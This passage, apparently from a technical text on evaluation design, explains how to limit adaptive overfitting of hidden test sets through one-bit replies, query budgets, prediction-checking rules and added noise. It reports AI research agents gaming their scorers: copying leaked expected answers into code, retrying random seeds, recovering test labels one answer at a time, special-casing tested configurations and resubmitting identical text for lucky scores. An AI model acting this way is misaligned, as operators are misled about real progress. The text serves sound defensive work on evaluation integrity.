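That explanation depends on there being a single best score. Many current benchmarks report separate results for several tasks, and a submission can fall short overall while setting a record on one task or under one weighting. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) analyzed how having several tasks affects the Ladder's protection. For any fixed number of tasks, the required test size still grows only with $\log k$. But if users may weight the tasks as they like, the extra test data needed to handle adaptivity grows exponentially with the number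 of tasks. Once that number reaches a constant multiple of $\log k$, the required size grows with $\sqrt{k}$, as it does when the operator has to score every submission accurately.

Restricting which comparisons users can make limits how much the feedback reveals about the test set. If users can only ask for the best score on one task at a time, ten tasks with a 5-point step allow about 200 reported improvements, compared with 20 for a single task.

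Allouah and Duchi also attacked archived results from four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. Each submission was a random rule for sending every prompt to one of two existing models, and the final submission took a majority vote among the rules that had received favourable feedback. They used one part of each task's examples to choose the two models, another to give feedback and a third to check the result. One version of the leaderboard released a submission's overall score only when it set a new record. The other released a submission's task scores only when no earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task.

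| Feedback | Score gap, 90th percentile (points) | Attacker falsely ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| New overall records only | 2.0 to 7.2 | 0.8% to 76% of trials |
| Task scores of unbeaten submissions | 4.6 to 11.9 | 88% to 100% of trials |

The ranges cover the four benchmarks, with 2,048 submissions on one and 32,768 on the others. Some of the gap comes from ordinary sampling differences between the part of the test set used for feedback and the part kept for checking. The false wins are harder to dismiss, since the attacker's final submission never ranked first on the checking part.

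Even the overall-records version did badly on some benchmarks, but it lacked the Ladder's margin, so it released a new score for any improvement. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on one benchmark, HELM Capabilities, the share of false wins fell from 56% to 8.4%. With task scores, the share fell only from 93% to 67%. Larger margins reduced false wins further but eventually increased the error, because the leaderboard also withheld real improvements.

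Their remedy, the Frontier Ladder, releases a set of task scores only if the set beats the earlier ones by a margin under at least one permitted weighting. It also adds noise, as the Shaky Ladder does. With a single score, its guarantee has the same $n^{-0.4}$ rate. It is not known how often developers run into this weakness when they are not trying to attack the benchmark.

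## Giving AI research agents one bit per submission

Bertran and colleagues used the one-bit ladder, which is the Ladder without its scores, to find out how much AI research agents lose when they see no numbers. Before the test, the operator sets a query budget $T$ and an improvement budget $K$, the number of times the reply can be "improved". The routine for each submission is:

1. Score the submission on the hidden test set.
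2. If it beats the best score so far, record it as the new best and reply "improved". Otherwise reply "not improved".
3. Stop after $T$ submissions or $K$ improvements, whichever comes first.

The first submission always counts as an improvement because there is no earlier score to beat. In the Ladder example with six submissions, all except the fifth would receive the response "improved". The team would not learn that the fifth fell 6.4 points short of the best.

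Blum and Hardt's Ladder required a submission to beat the previous best by a set margin. Here a gain of even one test item counts, so the improvement budget has to limit overfitting. The team with 40 useless tweaks adds them one at a time and keeps those that get "improved". Without an improvement budget, it ends up with a false gain of 3.2 points, the same as with exact scores. With a budget of $K = 7$, the test ends after the original model and six lucky tweaks, with a false gain of about 1 point.

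### Counting where the improvements can fall

The error margin comes from counting transcripts, as before, but the count only has to cover models that set a new best. Suppose the first three improvements come at submissions 1, 4 and 9. These three numbers determine all the replies before submission 9, and therefore which model the agent submits ninth.

The first improvement is always at submission 1. The other $j-1$ improvements up to the $j$-th can fall anywhere among the remaining $T-1$ submissions, which gives at most $\binom{T-1}{j-1}$ patterns. Hoeffding's inequality covers the model behind each pattern, and the union bound covers them all. If the operator divides the acceptable risk $\delta$ equally among the $K$ improvements, the margin for the $j$-th is

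$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln\binom{T-1}{j-1} + \ln(2K/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Bertran and colleagues chose $T = 50$ and $K = 7$. With 5,000 test items and 95% confidence for all seven improvements together, the margins are:

| Improvement | Possible patterns | Bits | Error margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 2nd | 49 | 5.6 | 3.1 |
| 3rd | 1,176 | 10.2 | 3.6 |
| 4th | 18,424 | 14.2 | 3.9 |
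| 5th | 211,876 | 17.7 | 4.2 |
| 6th | 1,906,884 | 20.9 | 4.5 |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 23.7 | 4.7 |

Early improvements have smaller margins because the agent has learned less about the test items by then. The first margin is 2.4 points instead of the usual 1.9 because it is allotted only a seventh of the acceptable risk. With fifty unrestricted pass-or-fail replies, the margin would be 6.2 points, so capping the improvements at seven cuts it by about a quarter.

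The operator can use these margins to check that the agent has made real progress. If the first model scores 70% and the seventh scores 80%, the first model's true score lies between 67.6% and 72.4%, and the seventh's lies between 75.3% and 84.7%. The intervals don't overlap, so the seventh model is better. If the total gain were less than 7.1 points, the intervals would overlap. The margins don't guarantee that each improvement is real, since all six lucky tweaks got the reply "improved".

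The operator has to fix the budgets for submissions and improvements before the test. If a run ends early, with its fourth improvement at submission 18, recalculating the margin with budgets of 18 and 4 gives 3.4 points instead of 3.9. The smaller margin isn't valid, because the shorter list of reply patterns leaves out models that the agent would have sent later if a different draw of test items had produced different replies.

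The operator may divide the risk unequally, as long as the division is also fixed in advance. An operator who cares mainly about the final model could assign it nearly all of the 5% risk, which would reduce its margin from 4.7 to 4.5 points.

### Eight tasks with and without scores

Bertran and colleagues ran the comparison on eight machine learning tasks. Five were classification tasks: predicting income from census data, classifying synthetic gene-expression data, judging whether film reviews are positive, and recognising images from two standard collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The other three involved training a language model, an image generator, and a reward model that predicts which of two chatbot responses people prefer.

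Each task had three separate datasets. The agent trained on the first, and the second was the hidden test set. The researchers used the third, which the paper calls the holdout, only to check the result after the run ended. For most tasks, they made the hidden test set and the holdout by randomly splitting the standard evaluation data in half, with 5,000 to 50,000 items in each.

The agents were instances of Anthropic's Claude Opus, working through the coding tool Claude Code. The evaluation program returned the full score in one condition and one bit in the other. The researchers ran each condition three times per task and kept everything else the same.

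The evaluation program enforced this restriction. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), where feedback was looser, failure reports printed the expected answers, and a Codex agent wrote them into its code. The paper draws several rules from such incidents, including one to isolate runs "by construction, not instruction".

On the untouched data, agents that received one bit matched or slightly exceeded those that received full scores on all eight tasks. For the five classification tasks, Bertran and colleagues also calculated margins for the models that set a new best, using the tighter formula for scores that are averages of right and wrong answers. These are the figures for the final model in each task:

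| Task | Hidden test items | Improvements | Measured score | 95% error margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene expression | 20,000 | 7 | 74.9% | 2.1 |
| Census income | 50,000 | 7 | 81.9% | 1.2 |
| Film reviews | 20,000 | 4 | 94.3% | 1.0 |
| ImageNet | 25,000 | 7 | 66.0% | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 7 | 93.9% | 2.5 |

The margins for all the improvements in these tasks ranged from about 0.6 to 2.5 points. The measured scores differed from the scores on untouched data by 0.0 to 1.9 points, which is within the margins. The formula doesn't apply to the other three tasks because their scores have no fixed upper limit.

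The largest of those gaps, 1.9 points, may not be pure chance. If a finished model has no adaptive overfitting, the difference between its scores on the two halves of the data has a standard deviation of at most half a point on any of these tasks, and the gap is about four times that. For an early CIFAR-10 model with an accuracy near 50%, the same gap would be only about two standard deviations. The bound allows some adaptive overfitting but limits its size.

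In four of the five tasks, the final model was the seventh improvement, which used up the improvement budget and ended the test. An operator who uses this rule should expect agents to reach the limit, particularly since a tiny gain uses as much of the budget as a large one.

### Why the agents lost so little

Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agents mostly chose between qualitatively different strategies whose effects were large enough to show up in a one-bit reply. An agent that switches to a better type of model doesn't need to know whether the gain was 3 points or 4.

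Chance rarely reverses the one-bit reply when improvements are as large as they were in these experiments. In the full-score runs, the first gene-expression models scored 57.3% on untouched data. The final one-bit model, after six further improvements, scored 74.9% on the hidden test set. This rough comparison gives about 3 points per improvement, roughly ten times the standard deviation of a score on 20,000 items. The same comparison gives 1.3 points for film reviews and 0.6 for census income, still several times the standard deviation in each case.

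The agents' instructions, which told them to keep a change if the metric improved and revert it otherwise, probably contributed as well. An agent that follows this routine uses only one bit of each score to decide what to keep, even when it can see every digit. Full scores could still help it choose what to try next, but they might have helped more if the design had let agents return to near misses or combine several partly successful changes.

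The agents also had other sources of information. Most tasks came with at least 20,000 training examples, and the agents could set some aside to compare models privately using full scores, as Chang and Lin did in the Causality Challenge. Well-known methods also exist for these tasks. Without any strategy advice or feedback from the hidden test set, fresh agents reached 91.1% on film reviews, only about 3 points below the final one-bit model. Short prompts were also enough to pass most of the successful strategies on to other agents. An agent would rely much more on the replies if the task had no standard method and little training data.

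Three runs per condition are too few to rule out a small loss. If the final score has a standard deviation of 1 point across runs, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so a real loss of half a point could easily go unnoticed. All the agents also used models from one family.

The experiment also can't show that one-bit replies reduce overfitting, because agents that received full scores hardly overfit. Their results on the hidden and untouched data stayed close together on all eight tasks. The agents had neutral instructions: "Try a range of approaches. Let the metric decide." The one-bit replies added a guarantee that the gap between hidden and untouched results would be small, and they reduced performance little or not at all.

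Neutral instructions don't always prevent the problem. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three language models speed up programs for graphics chips, with detailed feedback on a handful of test configurations. Nobody asked the models to exploit the test, but of the 53 programs that became faster on those configurations, 16 did not keep the gain on a new one. Many contained special code for the tested configurations. A few recognisable configurations are much easier to overfit than 5,000 hidden items, though.

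Gallego also proves that an agent can inflate its score at the square-root rate of the majority-vote attack using only one-bit comparisons, if its programs can behave differently on different test items. An operator who switches to one-bit replies therefore still needs to limit the number of replies.

### Where one bit should hurt

When gains are small, the one-bit reply is often wrong. Suppose a new version changes the outcome on 100 of 5,000 prompts and has a true advantage of 0.1 percentage points, or 5 prompts. Chance typically shifts the difference by about 10 prompts, so the reply is "not improved" about a third of the time. A change with no real effect gets "improved" almost half the time. With exact scores, the agent could see that the difference was only a few prompts and treat it as a tie.

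In mature systems, differences between candidates near a strong baseline often fall within the noise of the evaluation, according to *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026). Agents can mistake this noise for improvement even when they see the numerical scores. In the speedrun task from *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), rerunning the same configuration changed the result by more than most changes of configuration did. The agents claimed improvements several times more often than they occurred, and 194 of 324 follow-up experiments built on a success that wasn't real. One-bit replies would make this mistake harder to avoid, because the agent could not tell a large gain from a tiny one.

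A lucky early success can also hide a better approach. Suppose the first model has a true score of 80% but scores 81% by luck. The agent then tries a different approach, which has a true score of 80.8% and scores exactly that. The reply is "not improved", the same as if the new model had scored 20%. An agent that could see the exact scores would notice the near tie and might develop the second approach further. New approaches often start slightly behind because nobody has tuned them yet, so the one-bit ladder favours refining whatever succeeded first.

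Having several goals creates a different problem, because the operator has to combine them into one number before comparing submissions. A new model might refuse more dangerous requests but also more harmless ones, and the single reply "improved" wouldn't show this tradeoff. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* warns that an agent guided only by a combined score can choose a candidate that fails on an important part of the problem. The operator could run a separate one-bit ladder for each goal, but this would give the agent more bits. With three goals and seven improvements for each, the margin on 5,000 items rises from 4.7 to about 7.5 points.

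In some later experiments, agents did better with richer feedback. *MoMHa* (2026) studied a system that revises an AI agent's prompts and tools to improve accuracy and safety while using fewer tokens. On a synthetic text-classification task, its best accuracy was 41% when it received only scores and 57% when it received a full record of each example. The records let it find which step had failed and repair only that step. Adding written summaries to the scores, however, reduced accuracy to 35%. These are the best results during the search, so part of the gain may be overfitting.

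*Think in Strategies, Act with Tools* (2026) compared two levels of feedback for a language model that plans how to solve optimisation problems. On one problem, progress stopped by the 20th evaluation with the coarser feedback but continued with the fuller feedback. On another, both versions levelled off around the 40th evaluation, with the version given fuller feedback still ahead. Neither experiment tested one-bit replies, but they show that agents can use details that a score leaves out.

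### Later designs

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a stricter rule for AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves. In each round, the operator compares one or more proposed versions with the current one and reports only which version, if any, replaces it. To be accepted, a version must pass a paired test that accounts for every possible history of earlier decisions. The rule guarantees, at a chosen confidence level, that every accepted change is a real improvement, which the one-bit ladder doesn't guarantee.

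The standard of proof rises steeply as the test goes on. If the system proposes one version per round and the rule uses 95% confidence, the version that gains 65 prompts and loses 35 would pass in the first round. In round 50, after six accepted changes, a version that alters 100 outcomes would have to gain 87 and lose 13. The rule protects against lucky tweaks, but it also rejects many small improvements that are real.

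Sun and colleagues tested their rule on predicting forest cover, with 200 rounds and up to eight proposals per round. Every change it accepted was a real improvement, whereas up to 20.7% of the changes accepted under the other rules they tried were not. The final systems came within 0.04 points of the best alternatives. The model proposing the changes also received feedback on 20,000 separate development examples, so it did not have to rely on the operator's decisions for direction.

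They say earlier work, including that of Bertran and colleagues, doesn't account for what the decisions reveal. That criticism doesn't apply to the one-bit ladder, whose margin comes from counting the possible patterns of replies. The ladder does certify only scores, though, and not individual improvements. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) applies a similar count to coding agents that build up a bank of skills. Only accepted changes alter the bank, which limits the number of states it can reach and lets an operator calculate how many test items are needed.

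Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) considered one-bit replies in *VERSE* but chose to give more detailed feedback. Their system improves a coding agent's prompts and tools over six rounds, using a hidden test set of 50 programming tasks. After each round, the system receives its accuracy, a list of the tasks that its latest change fixed or broke, and a count of errors in its code. They argue that a language model can learn from this text, and that results on unseen tasks provide information that training results can't, because the system has already read every training attempt.

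One bit of feedback per round adds up to 6 bits over the run, compared with 34 for an accuracy score per round and as many as 475 for a list of every changed outcome. On 50 tasks, the usual formula gives a margin of error of 28 percentage points for one-bit replies and 52 for accuracy scores, and no guarantee for lists. Even a single submission with no feedback has a margin of 19 points. Because one-bit replies could not have given a useful guarantee on so small a test, Wang and colleagues lost little by sending more feedback. They measured the final result on more than 200 separate tasks.

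## Setting the query budget

An operator planning a test usually knows how much error the decision can tolerate and needs to find out how many replies that allows. Solving the margin formula for the number of bits gives

$$b = \frac{2n\varepsilon^2 - \ln(2/\delta)}{\ln 2}.$$

For the 5,000-prompt test with a tolerated margin of 5 points, $2n\varepsilon^2$ is 25. At 95% confidence, we subtract 3.7 and divide by 0.693, which leaves 30.7 bits. This allows 30 pass-or-fail replies, 13 replies on a five-grade scale, four whole-percent scores or two exact scores. Raising the confidence to 99% only reduces the number of pass-or-fail replies from 30 to 28.

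The number of pass-or-fail replies depends heavily on the tolerance:

| Test prompts | 2 points | 3 points | 5 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | – | – | 1 | 23 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 7 | 30 | 138 |
| 12,000 | 8 | 25 | 81 | 340 |
| 50,000 | 52 | 124 | 355 | 1,437 |

A dash means the margin is too wide even for one model scored once. With 5,000 prompts, halving the tolerance from 5 points to 2.5 cuts the budget from 30 replies to three. At a fixed tolerance $\varepsilon$, each additional pass-or-fail reply requires $\ln 2/(2\varepsilon^2)$ more prompts, which is 139 at 5 points and 866 at 2 points.

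Giving each submission its own prompts can be better than reusing them when replies are detailed. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2019) found that the guarantees for reusing data with noisy replies often fail to beat those for splitting the data unless the dataset is large. Splitting is also better here if the replies are exact scores. Four separate batches of 1,250 prompts give a joint margin of 4.5 points and let the team see three exact scores before its final submission, while reusing all 5,000 prompts allows only two. Reuse is far better when replies are only pass or fail.

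### Charging only for surprises

A budget of thirty replies is small for an agent that can submit all night. It lasts much longer if the submitter can predict most of the replies and the operator counts only those that differ from the prediction.

Dwork and colleagues proposed a rule of this kind, called SparseValidate. The submitter may ask any yes-or-no question about the hidden test set, worded so that "yes" is the unexpected answer. For example, a team might ask whether its model's score on the hidden test set differs by more than 5 points from its score on the team's own practice prompts. The operator sets two limits in advance, $m$ questions in total and $B$ answers of "yes", and stops answering when the submitter reaches either.

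A transcript is then a string of $m$ answers with at most $B$ of them "yes", so the number of possible transcripts is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{B}\binom{m}{j}.$$

With 1,000 yes-or-no questions and at most three unexpected answers, there are about 167 million possible sequences of answers, or 27 bits of feedback, and the margin of error on 5,000 prompts is 4.8 points. If the number of unexpected answers were unrestricted, the margin would be 26.4 points.

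| Unexpected answers allowed | Bits for 1,000 questions | Margin (points) | Bits for 1,000,000 questions | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 19.9 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 27.3 | 4.8 | 57.2 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 42.9 | 5.8 | 92.8 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 77.8 | 7.6 | 177.5 | 11.3 |

The one-bit ladder uses the same count, with "improved" as the rare answer. SparseValidate is more general because the question doesn't have to be about a score. For example, the operator could fit a statistical model to the hidden data and answer whether its parameters differ from those the team found.

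A "yes" almost always means that the practice score is off, most likely because the team has overfitted its practice prompts. If every practice score in the example equaled the model's true score, any "yes" would be a false alarm, and the chance of even one false alarm in all 1,000 questions would be at most 0.5%. A "no" is less reassuring, because the measured score can still be 5 points from the practice score, and the true score another 4.8 points from that.

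The submitter is responsible for choosing questions to which the answer will rarely be "yes". A team that predicts these answers badly can't ask its remaining questions, but the margin still holds.

### Predicting the score

SparseValidate reveals that a prediction was wrong but doesn't supply the right number. A related rule, guess-and-check, does both:

1. The submitter sends a model together with a predicted score.
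2. If the measured score lies within $\eta$ of the prediction, the operator replies "correct".
3. Otherwise the operator sends the measured score, rounded to steps of $\eta$, and records one mistake.
4. After $m$ mistakes the test ends.

For $k$ submissions, Goebels (2019), in *Description Lenght Bounds III*, a set of slides from the Bochum seminar, gives the cost as

$$m\left(\log_2(k+1) + \log_2\frac{1}{\eta}\right) \text{ bits.}$$

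For each mistake, the first term counts the bits needed to record when it happened, and the second counts the bits needed to record the corrected score. With 1,000 submissions, three mistakes and a tolerance of 2 points, the total is 47 bits. The measured scores have a margin of 6.0 points, and a reply can be another 2 points off, so the total error is at most 8.0 points. Under ordinary reporting, 47 bits would cover only seven whole-percent scores.

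An honest team with good practice data should rarely mispredict its hidden score by more than 2 points. Suppose the model's true score is 93% and the team has 5,000 practice prompts from the same population as the hidden test, none of which it has used for tuning. The difference between the practice and hidden scores has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so a gap that large occurs about once in 11,000 submissions. Repeated tuning on the practice prompts would inflate the predictions and make mistakes more common.

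Rogers and colleagues developed a version that doesn't need a limit on submissions or mistakes. Each prediction comes with an error margin, and the operator confirms the prediction only if the hidden score is close enough to guarantee that margin for the true score. A fixed schedule divides the acceptable risk among all possible transcripts, with smaller shares for later submissions and for transcripts with more mistakes. On 5,000 hidden prompts, the operator's own margin would be 2.2 points for the first submission. For the thousandth, it would be 4.3 points if every prediction had been right, or 7.2 points if three had been wrong and the operator had rounded the corrections to 2 points.

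In a simulation with 30,000 data points, the method used some of the data to make predictions and the rest to check them. Only four of 40,000 predictions failed. The guaranteed margin started at 6 points and grew after each failure, up to a limit of 17 points. It was almost always within a factor of two of the actual error.

The result depends on how the simulated analyst behaved. Most of its queries were random, and only about 200 were hard queries designed to exploit earlier replies. An agent that adapts every submission would probably make mistakes sooner. Prediction quality also matters a great deal. With 8,000 or more data points, using Thresholdout, a better prediction method with its own holdout, let the system answer nearly a hundred times as many queries.

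### A method that predicts for itself

The operator can also make the predictions, using only what earlier replies revealed. Dwork and colleagues analysed one such method, a version of Aaron Roth and Tim Roughgarden's Median Mechanism.

The operator starts with a list of every possible test set of a certain small size. For each submission, the operator calculates its score on every set still on the list and takes the median as the prediction. If the prediction is close to the measured score, the operator sends the prediction. If not, the operator sends the rounded measured score and crosses off every set that disagrees with it. This removes at least half the list, because the median was wrong.

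The list never becomes empty, because at least one small test set gives nearly the right score for every submission, so the number of mistakes is at most the number of times the original list can be halved. This limit grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, so in principle a large enough test set can support an enormous number of them.

The list is too long for the method to be usable in practice. Suppose each prompt has just 20 yes-or-no features. For 1,000 submissions and a tolerance of 5 points, Goebels's formula requires small test sets of 1,659 items. The list would then have about $10^{9988}$ entries, and the operator would have to score every submission on all of them. The limit on mistakes would be 33,180, which rules nothing out when there are only 1,000 submissions.

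The method also needs a lot of data. Dwork and colleagues' theorem requires about 2.8 billion test items to answer a million queries to within 10 points, again with 20 features per item. Rounding every score to the nearest 10 points would take about 480 million. The median method needs less data than rounding only when the number of queries reaches several million.

A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the computing problem entirely, because no efficient rule can accurately score every submission once there are more than roughly $n^2$ adaptive ones. An operator with a real test should therefore rely on the submitter's predictions.

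### Agents that share results share a budget

These calculations apply to a single transcript, and everyone who can act on the same replies shares that transcript and counts as one submitter. A company with three accounts is one submitter, and so is a group of AI agents that post their scores to a common forum. Agents that share code also count as one submitter if any of them used its scores to choose what to keep. Identical copies of a model are separate submitters as long as they can't communicate and nobody trained them on earlier replies.

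Suppose nine agents each get 30 pass-or-fail replies on the 5,000-prompt test. If they share everything, any of them can use all 270 bits, and the margin is 13.8 points. If they work in isolation and the operator picks the best of their nine final models, the choice adds only $\log_2 9$, or 3.2 bits, to each agent's 30, and the margin is 5.2 points.

Agents often work better when they share results than when they are isolated. An operator who wants them to share can give the group a single budget of 30 replies, about three per agent.

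Current experiments with AI research agents use far more feedback than that. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran teams of five Claude agents that trained small models to reduce problems such as deception and sycophancy. The agents shared a forum and a leaderboard, and each submission received an overall score, a result for each of three to five benchmarks, and a verdict on whether the model had lost general ability. A search produced roughly 150 scored methods. Even if each method received only one score, rounded to a whole percent, the scores would total about 1,000 bits. With 5,000 test items, that gives a margin of 26 percentage points.

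Chen and colleagues argue that their agents could not overfit a benchmark, because they submitted trained models and never saw the test examples. That protects against memorising answers, but not against choosing models with lucky scores. They acknowledge elsewhere that taking the best of about 150 noisy results biases the score upwards. Their stronger evidence comes from a separate benchmark that the agents never optimised, where the leading method beat the untrained model for all ten problems.

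### Nine agents with unlimited submissions

The most direct evidence about submission caps comes from an April 2026 experiment by Wen and colleagues. Nine Claude agents looked for ways to train a strong language model using only the judgements of a weaker one. They were scored on the share of the performance gap they recovered, where 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher and 1 meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Agents could send predictions on hidden test data to a remote server as often as they liked, and the server returned the score each time. They also shared findings and code, so they were in effect one submitter.

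According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers reached a score of 0.23 in seven days, while the agents reached 0.97 after five days and 800 combined hours of work. Some agents exploited the scoring server. In an extreme case, an agent tried many random seeds (the starting numbers that determine the chance elements of training), kept the model with the best score, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process. Agents also recovered test labels by changing one answer at a time.

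Wen and colleagues found that capping submissions stopped the agents' exploits only at very strict limits, such as about 10 submissions over hundreds of hours. Under any cap the researchers considered practical, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and the same exploits appeared.

This is consistent with the theory behind query budgets. The formula limits how misleading a score can become, not whether an agent will try to exploit it. Learning the labels of five test items is an exploit, but on a 5,000-item test it can add at most 0.1 percentage points. The formula also already covers a submitter who makes the best possible use of every reply, so careful budgeting by the agents doesn't widen the margin.

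The caps were also loose by the formula's standard, because each reply was a full score. On 5,000 items, ten exact accuracy scores give a margin of 9.4 points, and a 5-point tolerance allows only two such scores. The margin is relatively larger when accuracy is rescaled to a share of the performance gap. If the weak teacher and the ideal model were 20 points apart, a margin of 9.4 points would cover almost half the scale from 0 to 1. A practical cap would have needed much coarser replies. Wen and colleagues don't report how much the exploits inflated the score under each cap, so the experiment can't show how well the caps limited the inflation.

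Other exploits didn't depend on the replies. On maths problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it. On coding problems, an agent ran the code to see whether it worked. These tricks can raise the true score as well as the measured one, because they also work on new problems of the same kind. They defeat the purpose of the research without any adaptive overfitting, and no query budget can prevent them. Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries that used them.

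Tests on other data suggest that the best method had real value. It scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, twice the human result. The second-best method scored 0.75 on maths but worsened coding performance. When the researchers tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, it produced no statistically significant improvement. The agents had partly fitted their methods to particular models and datasets, which is a different problem from fitting them to particular test items.

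### How agents spend a limited budget

An agent may waste even a small number of submissions trying to get a lucky score. In 2026 a programmer described asking Claude Fable to write an algorithm that redraws images as polygons. The agent had practice images and could submit solutions for scoring on a hidden validation set. It was told that the real goal was to do well on a separate test set and that it should not overfit the validation set. It made 20 submissions, and the last 13 were the same algorithm with different random seeds.

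If those 13 versions were equally good and their errors independent, the best would score about 1.7 standard deviations above the average by luck alone, so choosing it would raise the validation score without improving the algorithm. The instructions may have encouraged this by telling the agent that it wasn't finished until it had submitted 20 times. An operator should present a budget as a maximum and let the agent stop early.

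Competition can have a similar effect. Arcadia Impact's *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes teams of four to six Claude agents that share a leaderboard and make a couple of hundred submissions in about 16 hours. One agent decided that its hidden score was mostly noise and sent more than ten near-identical submissions in a row. When the researchers asked about its goal, it said that the contest counted each agent's best score and that it would have stopped much earlier without the competition.

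In another of these experiments, language models judged a piece of writing, and the same text could score 5.75 once and 3.0 another time. The agents began resubmitting identical text, hoping for a better score. Arcadia Impact asked them to try new ideas and changed the scoring weights, but they soon went back to resubmitting.

An operator can make exact resubmissions useless by storing the first score and returning it each time. An agent can still get a new score by changing one word, so the operator should also remove the reward for luck, for instance by rescoring the finalists on fresh test items. A limit on total submissions then means that an agent trying its luck has fewer submissions left to test real ideas.

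### When the budget runs out

Once the submitter has used the last reply, the operator should stop sending feedback from that test set. The operator can keep scoring models privately, because scores that submitters never learn don't affect what they submit. A final verdict of "pass" or "fail" still counts as a reply if more submissions follow.

To continue giving feedback, the operator needs new prompts. If these are freshly drawn from the same population, the count of feedback bits restarts at zero, regardless of what the submitter learned from the old set. The operator can then release the old prompts as practice data.

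Operators benefit from deciding at the start whether to hold some prompts in reserve. With 10,000 prompts and a tolerance of 5 points, an operator can use them all in one test and give 66 pass-or-fail replies, or hold half in reserve and give 30 replies on each half. The second option allows six fewer replies in total, but it protects against an unexpected leak from the first half.

Extending the budget after a narrow failure invalidates the original count, and recalculating the margin afterwards doesn't fully fix the problem. Suppose an operator adds ten replies to a budget of 30 and reports the 40-bit margin, 5.6 points, with 95% confidence. The operator could have reported after 30 replies or after 40, and each report had up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the overall risk can be as high as 10%. After five such extensions, it can reach 30%.

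An operator can keep the freedom to continue by dividing the 5% risk in advance among an unlimited series of submissions, as Rogers and colleagues do. If the $j$-th submission gets a share of $6/(\pi^2 j^2)$, the shares add up to one. With pass-or-fail replies on 5,000 prompts, the margin is 5.6 points for the 30th submission, compared with 4.9 under a fixed budget of 30. It rises to 6.2 points for the 40th and 7.3 for the 60th. The operator can then stop or continue at any point, for any reason, as long as each report uses the margin for the number of replies the submitter has received.

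## Adding random noise or drawing random subsamples

Rounding, one-bit replies and the Ladder all protect a test by limiting how many different transcripts can occur. An operator can instead add random noise to each score. The operator can then report the score to any number of digits, because most of them carry no information about the test items.

Noise works much better than coarse replies against the majority-vote attack. On the 5,000-item test, 50 pass-or-fail replies with a pass mark of 50% only reduced the false gain from 4.0 points to 3.2. Normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5 points reduced it to about 0.6 points, because it hides nearly all the small score differences between coin-flip submissions that the attack depends on. An honest team can still tell a 60% model from an 80% model, which it could not do with a pass mark of 50% because both models would pass.

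### Hiding any single test item

Differential privacy measures this kind of protection. Its inventors wanted to publish statistics about a database without revealing any one person's record, and here the test items take the place of the people. Suppose two test sets, $S$ and $S'$, differ in a single item. A reply rule $M$ is differentially private if every possible reply is nearly as likely with one set as with the other. In symbols, for every collection $R$ of possible replies,

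$$\Pr[M(S) \in R] \le e^{\lambda}\,\Pr[M(S') \in R] + \gamma.$$

A smaller $\lambda$ means stronger protection, and $\gamma$ is a small allowance for exceptions. Most papers call these $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. For example, the operator could add noise with a scale of 1 point from a Laplace distribution, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of zero. Replacing one of 5,000 prompts changes the score by at most 0.02 points, which changes the probability of any reply by a factor of at most $e^{0.02}$, or about 2%. So one reply has $\lambda = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 0$.

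To see why this limits overfitting, take one test prompt and swap it for a fresh prompt from the population. The replies hardly change in probability, so neither does the submitter's choice of the next model. That model must therefore do almost as well on the fresh prompt as on the one that was in the test. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, average this argument over all the items and get

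$$\big|\mathbb{E}[\hat{s} - s]\big| \le e^{\lambda} - 1 + \gamma.$$

For $\lambda = 0.02$, the average inflation is at most 2 points, regardless of how many digits the reply contains.

A short reply does not guarantee differential privacy either. If a model is one prompt short of the pass mark, changing a single prompt can turn a certain "fail" into a certain "pass", and no finite $\lambda$ satisfies the definition when $\gamma$ is small. Dwork and colleagues therefore call the two kinds of protection incomparable.

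Smith points to two properties that make differential privacy convenient for adaptive testing. Further processing of the replies does not weaken the privacy guarantee, and the privacy losses from successive replies add up predictably, even when each query depends on earlier replies.

### Why noise copes better with many queries

In the worst case, the losses add, so $k$ replies have $k$ times the $\lambda$ of one reply. But each reply has its own independent noise, so the losses partly cancel. If the operator accepts a small $\gamma$, the total grows roughly with $\sqrt{k}$ when $\lambda$ is small.

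This slower growth determines the best amount of noise. With noise of size $\sigma$, each reply has a $\lambda$ of about $1/(n\sigma)$, and $k$ replies together have about $\sqrt{k}/(n\sigma)$. More noise reduces the overfitting but makes the reported scores less accurate. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the total error is

$$\sigma + \frac{\sqrt{k}}{n\sigma}.$$

The two parts of the error are equal when $\sigma^2 = \sqrt{k}/n$, and the error is then of order $k^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$. With exact scores, or with a fixed number of bits per reply, the error is of order $\sqrt{k/n}$. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the error by about 3 with noise and by 10 without it. Bassily and colleagues proved the rate for noise in terms of test size. To keep the error within $\varepsilon$, the operator needs about $\sqrt{k}/\varepsilon^2$ test items with noise, instead of $k/\varepsilon^2$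 without it.

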